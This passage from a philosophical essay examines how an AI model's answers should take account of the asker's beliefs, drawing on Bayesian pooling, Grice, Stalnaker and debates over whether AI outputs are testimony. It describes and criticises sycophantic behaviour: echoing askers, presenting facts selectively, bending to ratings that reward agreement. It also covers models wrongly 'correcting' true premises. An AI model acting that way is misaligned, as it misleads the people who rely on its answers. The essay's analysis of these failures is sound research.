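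So under the proportion rule the model should tell her that the market is 79 percent likely to be closed. If she adopts that figure, she has made the best use of the information she and the model have between them. But she may well weigh the answer against her own opinion, as people often do with advice. Then she counts her opinion twice, because she multiplies the odds by 3/7 again, and the odds that the market is closed fall to 81/49, a probability of about 62 percent.

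The difference can change what she does. Suppose the trip is worth making only if the market has at least a one-in-three chance of being open. The correct figure is 21 percent, so she should stay at home, but after double-counting she thinks it is 38 percent and goes.

The problem gets worse if she repeats that she is fairly sure and the model treats this as new evidence. The model now reports a 62 percent chance that the market is closed. She combines that with her own view and arrives at 41 percent, so she thinks the market is probably open, although she has learned nothing new. Unlike the assistant that echoes the asker, this model never abandons its own judgement, and its first answer was exactly right.

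Double-counting also happens when she and the model agree, though it matters less. Her confidence rises to 98 percent instead of 95. In both cases the error gives too much weight to her initial belief.

There is good evidence that people make this kind of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. The data best fit a model in which the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, though both came partly from the same X-ray. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already includes key test results, and so counts them again. They prove that when people ignore such overlap, an informative AI signal can make their decisions worse. So the conclusion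 of the argument from total evidence, that free information does no harm, holds only for someone who knows what the information already contains.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and she takes them as independent evidence. She learns nothing about the world, but her confidence grows, even if she has no wish to be right. This chatbot breaks the proportion rule that the model in the market example follows.

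### Giving two assessments instead of one

The asker's mistake was to combine her opinion with an answer that already included it. She could also make the opposite mistake, by accepting as final an answer that left her opinion out. These are her resulting probabilities that the market is closed:

| What the model reports | If she adopts the figure | If she combines it with her own view |
|---|---|---|
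| 90%, from the listings alone | 90% | 79% |
| 79%, from the listings and her belief | 79% | 62% |

Each report leads to the correct 79 percent if she uses it the right way, but she can't tell from "the market is probably closed" which kind she has received.

Under the separate-report rule, the model solves this by giving both assessments and labeling them. It might say that the market is about 90 percent likely to be closed based on the listings alone, but about 80 percent likely if her memory for such things is right seven times in ten. She can combine the first figure with her own opinion or adopt the second as it stands. The first figure satisfies the invariance rule, much as Dellsén's second doctor sets the first diagnosis aside. The second satisfies the proportion rule and lets her see how far her opinion moved the result.

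Pettigrew and Weisberg's results support this way of reporting. They show that multiplying someone else's probabilities by your own can have the same effect as learning her evidence, if her evidence is independent of yours and she started with no leaning either way. If you have seen a coin land heads 5 times in 20 tosses and a friend has seen 15 heads in 20 others, multiplying gives the opinion you would have had after seeing 20 heads in 40. If you know what leaning the other person started with, you can divide it out. Their results concern hypotheses about objective chance, such as the bias of a coin, but the market example is stipulated to meet the same conditions.

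An asker who knew that the model had counted her belief as evidence at odds of 7 to 3 against the claim could therefore recover the model's own assessment from the 79 percent. She would divide 27/7, the odds equivalent of 79 percent, by 3/7 to get odds of 9 to 1. In practice she won't know what weight the model used, so she would have to guess unless the model reported its own assessment separately.

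The most obvious drawback is length. Two assessments and an explanation are too much for a question about market hours, and a hurried reader may take the last number and combine it with her own view anyway.

The rule also relies on the asker to pool the model's information with her own, or at least to recognise when the model has already done so. Kong and colleagues studied 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's information only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. If the asker in the market example discounted the model's 90 percent that heavily, she would put the chance that the market was closed at only 44 percent. Reporting the pooled figure of 79 percent wouldn't help unless she adopted it outright. If she discounted it in the same way and combined it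 with her own view, she would arrive at 39 percent.

Finally, a model can't always tell what it would have said without the asker's view. Elga observes that you can set aside what the tabloids say about Jennifer Lopez and still have an opinion of her, but you can't say what you would think of her if you set aside the existence of the earth. On the market question, the model can answer as if she hadn't mentioned her belief. That is harder if she has spent an hour describing her marriage and then asks whether her husband is selfish, because her view of him has shaped nearly everything the model knows about the case.

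### How much weight a stranger's opinion deserves

Defenders of the invariance rule can accept all the arithmetic and reply that a model rarely knows the number that matters most. In the market example, it knew that the asker was right 70 percent of the time. A real model usually meets a stranger who has typed two sentences, and the correct answer depends heavily on how reliable she is:

| How often the asker is right | Correct probability that the market is closed |
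|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |

Elga explains how to use an adviser's opinion once one has rated her judgement, but he has no substantive answer to how one should rate it, which he calls a huge and difficult question that differs from one subject to another. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that one could use Bayes's rule to calculate how far a language model's answer should move if one knew the model's initial confidence and the source's reliability, but that in conversation these usually aren't known. They leave open how much a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise should count, and think it depends on the stakes and on what role people want the system to play.

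Supporters of the proportion rule have a good answer to part of this. Ignoring the asker's belief on a yes-or-no question amounts to assuming that she is right half the time, so it isn't neutral. If a model is unsure how reliable she is, it should use an average. Suppose half of all askers are right 90 percent of the time, the other half do no better than a coin toss, and the model can't tell them apart. It should treat each asker as right 70 percent of the time and report 79 percent, which will be correct on average across the askers who disagree with its listings.

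But that figure is wrong for every one of them. The reliable askers should have heard 50 percent, and the others 90. A model that tries to do better has to rely on cues such as a confident tone or a claim of expertise, which anyone can supply. If it treats a self-described expert as right 90 percent of the time when she is right 60 percent of the time, it will report 50 percent when the correct figure is 86. If it ignored her, it would report 90 percent, which is only four points too high.

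Rating askers by their other opinions would create a different problem, because a model would then defer more to askers who shared its politics. In Elga's example, Ann thinks her friend Beth is wrong about most of the moral questions connected with abortion, and so gives Beth's view of abortion little weight. Elga accepts that, in practice, his rule will have people defer most to those who already think like them. That may be reasonable for Ann, but few people would want it from a system that serves everyone.

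How much these objections matter depends on the question. Most askers know little about the effects of fasting in published trials that the model doesn't, so it loses little by ignoring their beliefs and risks a lot by overrating them. But when the question is whether a particular street floods, the model could easily lose more by ignoring a resident's belief than it risks by overrating it. If the resident is right 90 percent of the time, a model that ignores her will report 90 percent when the correct figure is 50.

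A separate report doesn't help the model determine how reliable the asker is, but it lets her see what the model assumed. An asker who learns that the model treated her as right seven times in ten can correct that figure if she knows better. Even if she overrates herself, she still has the model's first assessment, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her reliability.

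## The case for fitting an answer to its hearer

Suppose a doctor and a parent each ask an AI assistant whether antibiotics help with a cold, and it tells both of them, correctly, that a cold is a viral infection. The doctor concludes that antibiotics won't help, but the parent thinks antibiotics kill viruses, so she concludes that they will. The assistant's answer was true, but it could have avoided misleading the parent only by noticing what she believed.

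The invariance and proportion rules are mainly about what verdict the model should give. Those who want answers to fit the hearer add that the model should express its verdict in a way that leaves this particular asker knowing it, and they base this requirement on the purpose of assertion.

### What speaker and hearer take for granted

Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) starts from the observation that, in a simple exchange of information, people say things so that others will learn something they didn't know. Speakers rely on common ground, which in the simplest case is what everyone in the conversation believes, believes that the others believe, and so on.

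In *Stalnaker on Assertion*, Sider describes how an assertion changes the common ground. What the people talking take for granted leaves some possibilities open. An assertion removes the possibilities that conflict with it, unless someone objects.

This explains what goes wrong for the parent. Suppose she isn't sure what causes colds, and thinks antibiotics will help if the cause is a virus and won't otherwise. She has two open possibilities: the cold is viral and antibiotics help, or it isn't viral and they don't. The assistant has three short, true answers available, and all of them fail:

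| What the assistant tells her | What she concludes |
|---|---|
| "A cold is viral." | Antibiotics will help. |
| "Antibiotics won't help with a cold." | A cold isn't viral. |
| "A cold is viral, and antibiotics won't help." | Nothing she thought possible is left, so something must be wrong. |

The second answer gives her the right verdict but also a new false belief, so when her child gets flu, which she knows is viral, she will ask for antibiotics. The third is what Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls "self-defeating", because it conflicts with what the hearer presupposes. She has to give up an assumption or reject the answer, and she has no way of telling which. She needs to hear that antibiotics don't kill viruses.

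The doctor doesn't need to hear that. On Stalnaker's account, asserting what both sides already presuppose is an attempt to do something already done. It can also mislead. Grice (1975) holds in *Logic and Conversation* that people in conversation expect one another to contribute what its purpose requires. Under his maxims of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more so. His maxim of relation is "Be relevant." Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much, because doing so may only waste time, but he noted that hearers may look for a point in the surplus. A doctor who gets a lesson on viruses may wonder what mistake the assistant thinks she has made.

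### Norms that mention the hearer

Most proposed norms of assertion concern only the speaker, who must, for example, know what she asserts. A few philosophers include the hearer in the norm. In *On the Nature of Presupposition*, García-Carpintero defends the rule that one must assert something only if doing so puts one's audience in a position to know it. He argues that if only the speaker's knowledge mattered, it would be correct to assert anything that it was correct to presuppose, which seems wrong. In *Assertion and the provision of knowledge*, Pelling (2013) proposes that an assertion is proper only if it is fit to give a hearer knowledge. An assertion can be fit in this sense even if bad luck intervenes, such as when the hearer doesn't catch what the speaker said.

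Both norms require a model's assertions to be true, because nobody can know a falsehood, so they don't let a model tell people whatever they will accept. A model would break both if it tried to calm the parent by telling her that antibiotics would help. The norms also don't excuse silence towards a stubborn asker. Being in a position to know something doesn't require believing it, so a model can put her in that position even if she refuses to listen.

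Exaggeration is a more serious temptation for a speaker who cares what the hearer ends up believing. If the asker in the market example discounted what she was told as heavily as people did in Kong and colleagues' study, the assistant would have to report 99.96 percent instead of 90 for her to reach the correct 79. The hearer-directed norms forbid this too, because the listings don't support 99.96 percent and she can't come to know that they do.

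Willard-Kyle (2021), in *P, but you don't know that P*, raises a good objection to making the hearer's knowledge a condition of proper assertion. Christopher Robin tells Winnie the Pooh that he is braver than he believes. Pooh can't know this, because believing it would make it false, yet there is nothing wrong with saying it. There is also nothing wrong with telling a committed denier that global warming is real, even though he will never believe it. Willard-Kyle concludes that whether an assertion is proper depends on the speaker's grasp of the facts. Pelling later decided that his own version of the hearer norm fits telling someone something better than asserting in general. The narrower norm would still cover an assistant's replies, but Willard-Kyle's examples are also cases of telling, so they count against it too.

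The objection is weaker against Kelp and Simion's account in *Sharing Knowledge*. They hold that the function of assertion is to share knowledge, and that an assertion is good if it is disposed to produce knowledge in its hearers under normal conditions. They judge whether an assertion is permissible by the familiar rule that the speaker must know what they assert, which they derive from the same function. Speakers who don't know something can rarely bring others to know it, so the rule raises the share of assertions that succeed. Christopher Robin's remark is therefore permissible, even though Pooh can't learn from it.

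Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, finds much of this plausible but doubts that assertion has only one function. He thinks that by Kelp and Simion's own test, it also serves to build social connections and to help people understand one another's point of view, much as a sweater may exist both to keep its wearer warm and to make him look good. If building connections is one of the things that make an assertion good, then sycophantic agreement may be good in that respect even when it leaves the asker ignorant. But someone who asks whether a drug works clearly wants knowledge, and a friendly wrong answer doesn't give it to her.

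### The same verdict in different words

Suppose the doctor wants to know whether the evidence supports prescribing antibiotics for a cold to head off complications, and the parent wants her child to get better. Suitable answers might differ like this:

| Part of the answer | For the doctor | For the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Antibiotics don't help with an ordinary cold | The same |
| Confidence | High | The same |
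| How antibiotics work | Left out | They act on bacteria and don't kill viruses, which cause colds |
| Harms | Side effects and resistance, in a phrase | They can cause diarrhoea and rashes, so taking them "just in case" has a cost |
| What to do next | Which signs suggest a bacterial complication | What eases a cold, and when the child should see a doctor |

Read literally, the invariance rule forbids the behavior in the third row, because the model asserts something to the parent that it doesn't assert to the doctor, and does so because of what the parent believes. The fault is in the rule's wording. The rule was meant to stop a model's verdicts from changing with the asker, and no verdict differs here. If the doctor asked whether antibiotics kill viruses, she would get the same "no", with the same confidence. A better version would require the model to give every asker the same verdict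 on any given claim, but let the asker's beliefs affect which claims it states.

The doctor's profession shouldn't soften the verdict either. If she wrote that in her experience antibiotics clear up a cold within a week, she would need a different explanation from the one given to the parent, perhaps that most colds clear up in about a week without them.

### Questions that assume something false

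Sometimes the belief is built into the question. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) includes a request to analyse how continuous interest-rate cuts pushed Bitcoin past $200,000 in 2024. Bitcoin got nowhere near that price that year. The asker presupposes the rise rather than asserting it, which means she treats it as information that both sides already share. García-Carpintero describes a test for the difference. A hearer can naturally object to a presupposition with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that...", but the same objection to the speaker's main point sounds odd.

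People usually let presuppositions pass. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that she has a sister, but he accepts it without comment. This habit, known as accommodation, saves a lot of time, but it is harmful when a model accommodates a false presupposition. If someone asks why Bitcoin rose when it didn't, a model that lists reasons reinforces her mistake by giving her an explanation for it.

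A supporter of invariance might suggest that the model turn every "why did X cause Y?" into "did X cause Y?" and answer that. This is sensible, but the model must first notice what the asker has assumed. It must then point out the assumption to her, or its answer to a question she didn't ask will look like an evasion.

Models often fail to correct false claims. *Knowing but Not Correcting* finds that they are less likely to do so when asked to carry out a routine task. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries with five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering still left 26 to 42 percent of the false claims unchallenged.

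However, making a model more suspicious can make its answers worse. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested methods for catching false presuppositions. The methods that caught more of them also tended to "correct" more true ones. They were weak at fact-checking, where models rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. On one set of synthetic questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94 percent of the false presuppositions, but also 24 percent of the true ones.

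That error rate matters because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and judged that about 13 contained a false presupposition. If Gemini's rates held for those questions, it would rightly object to about 12 of the 100 and wrongly object to about 21, so nearly two in three of its corrections would be mistakes. A mistaken correction also violates the hearer-directed norms, since it can talk someone out of something she knew. A model that can't confirm a premise should therefore say so, rather than say that the premise is false.

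### Questions asked inside a practice

Someone who asks what the Tower card means in tarot presupposes a system in which cards have meanings. An assistant can answer that it stands for sudden upheaval without endorsing fortune-telling, because the answer is a true report of how tarot readers interpret the card. Stalnaker allows that the common ground of a conversation may include things people assume only for the time being, or even a pretence that they all recognise as one. A warning that tarot has no predictive power would be out of place, since the person didn't ask whether tarot works.

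This works only as long as both sides understand the assumption in the same way. If the asker says the card has convinced her to sell her house before the upheaval comes, she is relying on it as a prediction. The assistant can't then keep talking as if the cards were informative, because she would reasonably think it shares her belief. If she asks directly whether tarot can predict the future, the assistant should tell her "no", just as it would tell a sceptic.

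People sometimes ask about a practice because they plan to rely on it. "Which homeopathic remedy is for fever?" has the same form as the question about the Tower, but a parent with a sick child probably means to use the answer as medicine. An assistant that only reported what homeopaths recommend would leave her with a false belief about what will help.

### Misleading with true sentences

The most worrying objection is that fitting an answer to the hearer gives a model a respectable excuse for telling people only what they want to hear. In the fasting example, if the benefits described to the hopeful asker are real, she came to know each of them, so each sentence meets García-Carpintero's and Pelling's requirements. But the reply as a whole left her with an overly favorable view of fasting.

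In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, Barb is asked whether she is going to Paul's party and replies that she has to work. If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she hasn't lied, but she may well have misled the person who asked. According to Grice's theory, hearers assume that a speaker is giving them as much information as they need, so a speaker who quietly holds some back is liable to mislead them.

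Sathyanathan and colleagues found something similar in language models. They read 240 responses in which two openly available models had supported false claims, along with the models' reasoning. In 43 percent of the responses, the models had presented supporting information selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. Some of these responses contained plain falsehoods, so fewer than 43 percent relied on selection alone.

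A norm that applies to one sentence at a time can't rule out such answers. Jennifer Lackey, whose norm requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, adds a separate norm against misleading, as Willard-Kyle notes. The hearer-directed view needs a similar norm, which follows from its own reasoning. If a reply is meant to leave the asker knowing something, the most important thing for her to know is the answer to her question, and she must be able to infer it correctly from the whole reply. A model may then leave out a fact because the asker already knows it or because it has no bearing on her question, but never because it is unwelcome.

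One way to check this is to imagine each asker also reading the other's answer. Neither should change her mind about the question they both asked. The doctor would find the parent's answer elementary, and the parent might not follow all of the doctor's, but both would still think that antibiotics don't help with a cold. The fasting replies fail this test because the hopeful asker would become less confident after reading the reply to the sceptic.

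Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, automate part of such a check. They ask a model the same question with opposite assumptions attached and measure how far its agreement shifts. The shift fell close to zero in most models when they first worked out their answer under the opposite assumption, but telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes made it larger. Because they measured sycophancy from one-word answers, their score can't detect a one-sided choice of facts. To test for that, researchers would need to show people the full replies and compare what they conclude.

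An assistant can also have good reasons to leave out bad news. A patient may ask how a treatment works and say that she doesn't want to hear her chances of survival. Grice points out that a speaker can openly opt out of being as informative as usual, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. An assistant can do the same by telling the patient that it has left out the survival figures. She then won't mistake the omission for good news, and she can ask for the figures later if she changes her mind.

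## The view that an AI's answers are not testimony

The invariance rule, the proportion rule and the idea of fitting answers to the hearer all assume that an assistant can tell people things, which some philosophers deny. On their view, an assistant's "antibiotics won't help" is more like the number on a bathroom scale than like a doctor's remark, so norms of assertion don't apply to it.

Even if an AI's answers are not testimony, people can learn from them, as they learn their weight from a scale. The dispute is about what entitles people to believe an answer and who is at fault when it is wrong.

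### Giving one's word

The view draws support from the assurance theory of testimony. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that telling someone something gives him a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. A wet pavement is evidence of rain without anyone being responsible for it, whereas a speaker who tells someone that it rained explicitly takes responsibility for the truth of her statement. On Moran's account, taking this responsibility is what makes her words a reason to believe it.

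Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, illustrates the difference with an example. A woman tells a man who plainly needs to know the time that it is noon, and he doesn't treat her telling him as any reason to believe it. She can fairly feel slighted. She would have less cause to if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post and so doubted the watch rather than her. Hinchman explains this by arguing that telling someone something invites them to trust you. If the man accepts the invitation, the woman becomes accountable to him in particular. If somebody then challenges him about the time, he can turn to her for a reason, and if she has none, she has misled him.

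Suppose a woman tells a hopeful friend that the evidence for fasting looks good, and tells a sceptical friend that it looks weak. She has vouched for both claims, and they can't both be true. If an assistant does the same, but it can't take responsibility for a claim, then no one has vouched for anything to either asker. Each asker has at most some evidence, like a person who overhears a remark, and can properly complain only that the evidence was poor.

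An assistant gives reasons, often good ones, when an asker challenges it. But a speaker who answers for a claim also has something to lose if the reasons fail.

### Trust in people and trust in objects

Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion by considering trust. People trust an object, such as a parachute or an air conditioner, when they rely on it to do something. Interpersonal trust takes more than reliance. For example, a customer may rely on a careless tax adviser because the adviser's boss audits his work, but still not trust him. Someone let down by a person she trusted has been betrayed, whereas an object that fails her has only disappointed her expectations.

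Pritchard then proposes a minimal condition for trusting an informant in the interpersonal way: she must present what she believes to be true. A liar fails this condition even if her lie happens to be true. But nobody can believe something without understanding it, and Pritchard holds that generative AI understands nothing it produces, because it has only learned from huge datasets to mimic human thought. He concludes that it can't be honest or dishonest, and in this respect is more like a thermometer than a liar. People who trust it as they would a person are subject to the ELIZA effect (named after an early chatbot), the tendency to read thought into humanlike output.

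If he is right, sycophancy isn't a form of dishonesty. An assistant that tells the hopeful asker that fasting looks promising isn't contradicting its own judgement, because it has none.

### The creationist teacher

Pritchard supports his condition with a case that Jennifer Lackey devised for another purpose and retells in *on testimony*, an interview with Richard Marshall. An elementary school teacher is a devout creationist who rejects all the evidence for evolution, so she neither believes nor knows that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She still researches evolutionary theory for her biology lessons and reliably teaches her pupils this fact.

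Lackey holds that the pupils come to know something their teacher doesn't. This counts against the traditional view that a speaker must have knowledge before she can pass it on, like a bucket of water in a bucket brigade. In Lackey's second case, a student reading Descartes comes to doubt reality so strongly that he no longer knows there is a café around the corner. He can still direct a passer-by to it, and the passer-by then knows where it is. Lackey concludes that people learn from one another's words rather than from one another's states of knowing.

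Pritchard agrees that the pupils can and should rely on the teacher, but he denies that she is trustworthy. He imagines a pupil who gave up the creationist beliefs of a religious upbringing because of these excellent lessons and later discovers that the teacher never believed what she taught and said only what her job required. Pritchard expects the pupil to feel betrayed.

The two conclusions are compatible, since Lackey's is about whether the pupils gain knowledge and Pritchard's is about whether their teacher deserved their trust. Someone who asks whether a drug works mostly needs the knowledge. On Lackey's account, she might get it from an assistant that believes nothing, as long as its words are reliable.

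But the teacher is a poor model for a sycophantic assistant, because she gives every pupil the same lesson. Suppose she taught evolution to the children who already accepted it and creationism to the rest. The first group would still hear the truth, but what she told them would depend on their opinions instead of the biology books, and Lackey could no longer explain their knowledge by the reliability of her words. In the original case, the teacher's disbelief did no harm because neither it nor the pupils' beliefs affected what she taught.

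Some philosophers reply to Lackey that the knowledge came from an earlier source and only passed through the teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the biologists who wrote the teacher's books presumably knew that humans evolved. Lackey and others have offered counterexamples to this reply too. Even if the reply succeeds and extends to assistants trained on the writing of people who knew their subjects, it doesn't support an assistant that takes its verdict from the asker, because the asker is then the source of the answer.

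### What it takes to punish a speaker

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their purpose is to convey how things are. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model that has only been pre-trained to continue text doesn't meet the first requirement. A model trained further for correctness or "groundedness" may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that even this model can't assert, because nobody can sanction it.

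This may seem odd, since people constantly give chatbots bad ratings. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanction, as Butlin and Viebahn understand it, has three parts:

- the people a speaker deals with keep track of its credibility;
- the speaker responds to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can track how accurate a chatbot is, and a model whose developers train it on human ratings may count as responding, but the last condition is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a feedback button, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people report a wrong reading. It responds to complaints, but they don't punish it. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that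 current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

The account assumes that people complain about errors, but askers who can't check an answer may instead complain when it contradicts them. Suppose the assistant from the echo calculation, whose own judgement is right 90 percent of the time, serves askers who are right 60 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the askers mark down every answer they disagree with, they will reject 42 answers in 100, and 36 of those will be correct. They will also approve four of the ten wrong answers, because they made the same mistakes themselves. If people used the thermometer's button this way, it would recalibrate the reading towards what they expected to see.

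Ratings like these measure agreeableness, so a model that responds to them isn't responding to a record of its credibility. They also cast doubt on whether the model's outputs function as descriptions. If outputs get their function from what training rewarded, then rewarding agreement makes agreeing part of that function. A sycophantic model would therefore be further from making assertions than an equally fluent blunt one.

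Penalties for disagreement don't always rule out assertion, though. A courtier whose king punishes bad news still makes assertions, perhaps because many other people would blame him for saying something false. Whether a model's answers are assertions depends largely on whether anyone penalises its errors as consistently as askers penalise its disagreement. Evaluators with an answer key can do that, but only for questions with known answers.

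### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from morality. A cooperative speaker, in Grice's sense, gives proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. If she wants information, that means giving her an answer that is relevant, informative and true. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect. The argument then runs as follows:

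1. When a joint activity depends on cooperation, respect calls for respect in return, because anyone who takes the benefit without reciprocating is free riding.
2. So if language models had discursive respect for people, people would owe it to them.
3. People don't owe it to them. Someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the tab on a chatbot in mid-answer owes it nothing.
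4. So models don't have discursive respect, and they can't be cooperative speakers.
5. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that cooperative speakers do. So models can't assert.

Almotahari doesn't deny that an accurate model could pass on knowledge. It might do so roughly as macaques do, through reliable signals, which is different from giving one's word.

The argument is weakest where it infers what a model is disposed to do from what people owe it. People may owe it nothing because they can't harm it. Almotahari suggests something close to this when he proposes that speakers are owed discursive respect because its absence can make them "feel small". A system without that vulnerability might still identify what an asker wants to know and answer truthfully every time. Almotahari could reply that such a disposition isn't respect, since it creates no obligations.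 That may be so, but the asker would still learn what she wanted to know.

Arguments of this type can also be reversed. In a keynote talk, Schlangen (2025) presented the argument that assertion requires personhood and language models aren't persons, so they don't assert. He also presented the argument, from the same premise, that models do assert, so they must be persons. Schlangen himself concluded that chatbots produce only "loose talk". Someone who finds it obvious that models assert, but absurd that they are persons, will reject the premise that assertion requires personhood.

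### Testimony without a person

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, does reject premises of this kind. Philosophers commonly assume that a testifier must have intentions, be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust, not merely rely on. Freiman accepts that machines meet none of these conditions, but thinks the conditions show only that philosophers have modelled testimony on people.

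Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that state or imply a proposition, that an AI generates and delivers without direct human involvement, and that strike the hearer much as a person's testimony would. A chatbot's answer about vaccines is AI-testimony, whereas a text message from someone's brother is still the brother's testimony when a phone reads it out. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for the truth of AI-testimony, but leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them.

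This is a better description of how people use assistants than the comparison with thermometers, but it doesn't adequately explain when people should believe what assistants tell them. Freiman's definition of knowledge from AI-testimony adds only that the proposition is true. If an asker guesses correctly and an assistant that echoes everyone repeats her guess, the definition, taken literally, implies that she gains knowledge from the assistant.

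Lackey's view supplies the missing condition by requiring the words to be reliable. However, as Freiman points out, Lackey herself holds that people acquire testimonial beliefs from persons. Still, her explanation of what the pupils learn depends on the reliability of what their teacher says, and an assistant's statements can be reliable too.

Lackey also requires the hearer to have positive reasons for accepting what she hears. In one of her examples, someone finds a diary that an alien has dropped, written in what looks like English. It would be irrational to believe it, since for all the reader knows, aliens write their diaries as fiction. Someone asking an AI has more to go on, such as earlier answers she could check. But if she mostly checked answers on subjects she already understood, an assistant that merely echoed her beliefs would usually have been right too.

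Williams and Bayne doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. A toddler who says "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today hasn't clearly asserted anything, but she is on the way to it. They call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same category, though for different reasons. Like speakers who assert things, chatbots defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported.

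This part of their case is weaker when an assistant's answers depend on the asker. An assistant that withdraws a correct answer because someone typed "are you sure?" hasn't retracted an unsupported claim, since nobody has shown that the claim was unsupported. And if it gives two people opposite verdicts, it contradicts itself, but neither asker can see the contradiction.

### Whether models only mimic thought

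Pritchard's argument about interpersonal trust depends on the premise that generative AI merely mimics thought. For the claim that it doesn't understand its own language, he cites a 2019 paper by Melanie Mitchell and a 2023 newspaper article by Noam Chomsky and colleagues. He also cites a 2025 paper on the idea that AI only appears to reason. Mitchell's paper appeared three years before ChatGPT. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent and leaves open whether agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, might be different. He doubts it, because agentic AI is an extension of generative AI. He also describes agentic AI as still to come, though it is already in wide use.

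Models now prove mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before, some of them with proofs that software can check step by step. They had no human proof to copy, and an invalid proof would fail the check however expert it sounded. If this is mimicry, mimicry can include working out something new. But this doesn't establish that a model believes what it tells an asker. A chess program can find moves that no one has played, and few people would say that it believes anything.

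A more direct test is whether a model has internal states that track truth and influence its answers. Williams and Bayne describe a 2024 experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that corresponded to whether a statement was true or false. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that language models probably have states that are at least somewhat like beliefs. The experiment covered only two models, now old, and other researchers have urged caution about similar results. But it is hard to reconcile with Pritchard's claim that there is no credible way of construing a model as presenting what it believes.

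This kind of evidence could change the criticism of a sycophantic assistant, though it doesn't make the assistant any more trustworthy. If a model's internal state marks a claim as false and the model agrees with the asker anyway, it fails Pritchard's condition the way a flatterer does and a thermometer can't, by presenting as true something that it, in some thin sense, takes to be false.

### If the assistant is an instrument

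Some scholars liken learning from a chatbot to learning from an instrument. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, class the beliefs people form from chatbots as instrumental beliefs, like those they form by reading a thermometer. They also note that people can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and challenge its mistakes. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and connects it with the way people learn from scientific instruments.

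If a thermometer drifted towards whatever its reader expected, a father who feared that his daughter had a fever might see 39 degrees, while her mother, who thought she was fine, might see 37. They would throw the thermometer away, though neither would accuse it of lying. The echo calculation explains why, and it doesn't assume that the assistant asserts, believes or vouches for anything. Pritchard himself denies that generative AI deserves even the trust people place in objects, because he thinks it could too easily be wrong.

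The rival positions also have counterparts among instruments. A medical risk calculator can reasonably use a patient's own report of her symptoms, as long as the doctor who reads the result knows this. A thermometer can switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit to suit its reader without changing the temperature it reports. So denying that assistants testify leaves open how their answers should depend on the asker, but makes this a question about what developers should build.

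It is harder to say whether developers are also responsible for each thing an assistant tells people. One proposal treats the assistant as a proxy, like a girl who speaks for her father when he sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position. Nobody at the company decided to tell this asker anything about fasting. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that people who speak to each other take on commitments as particular speakers, so an owner who is absent from the conversation is an awkward substitute for the chatbot.

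A developer can, however, testify about the instrument itself. A thermometer company tells a parent that its readings are accurate to within a tenth of a degree, and it is responsible for that claim, though it never tells her that her child has a fever. An AI company could likewise tell askers whether its assistant's verdicts shift with their opinions, and by how much. That would be ordinary testimony, and if it were false, the company would have betrayed the people who relied on it.

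## Whether an answer that follows the asker can give knowledge

An assistant that always agrees with the asker can still be right most of the time. If 1,000 people each ask it a yes-or-no question and 900 of them lean towards the right answer, 90 percent of its answers will be true, but it will be wrong for all 100 people who needed correcting.

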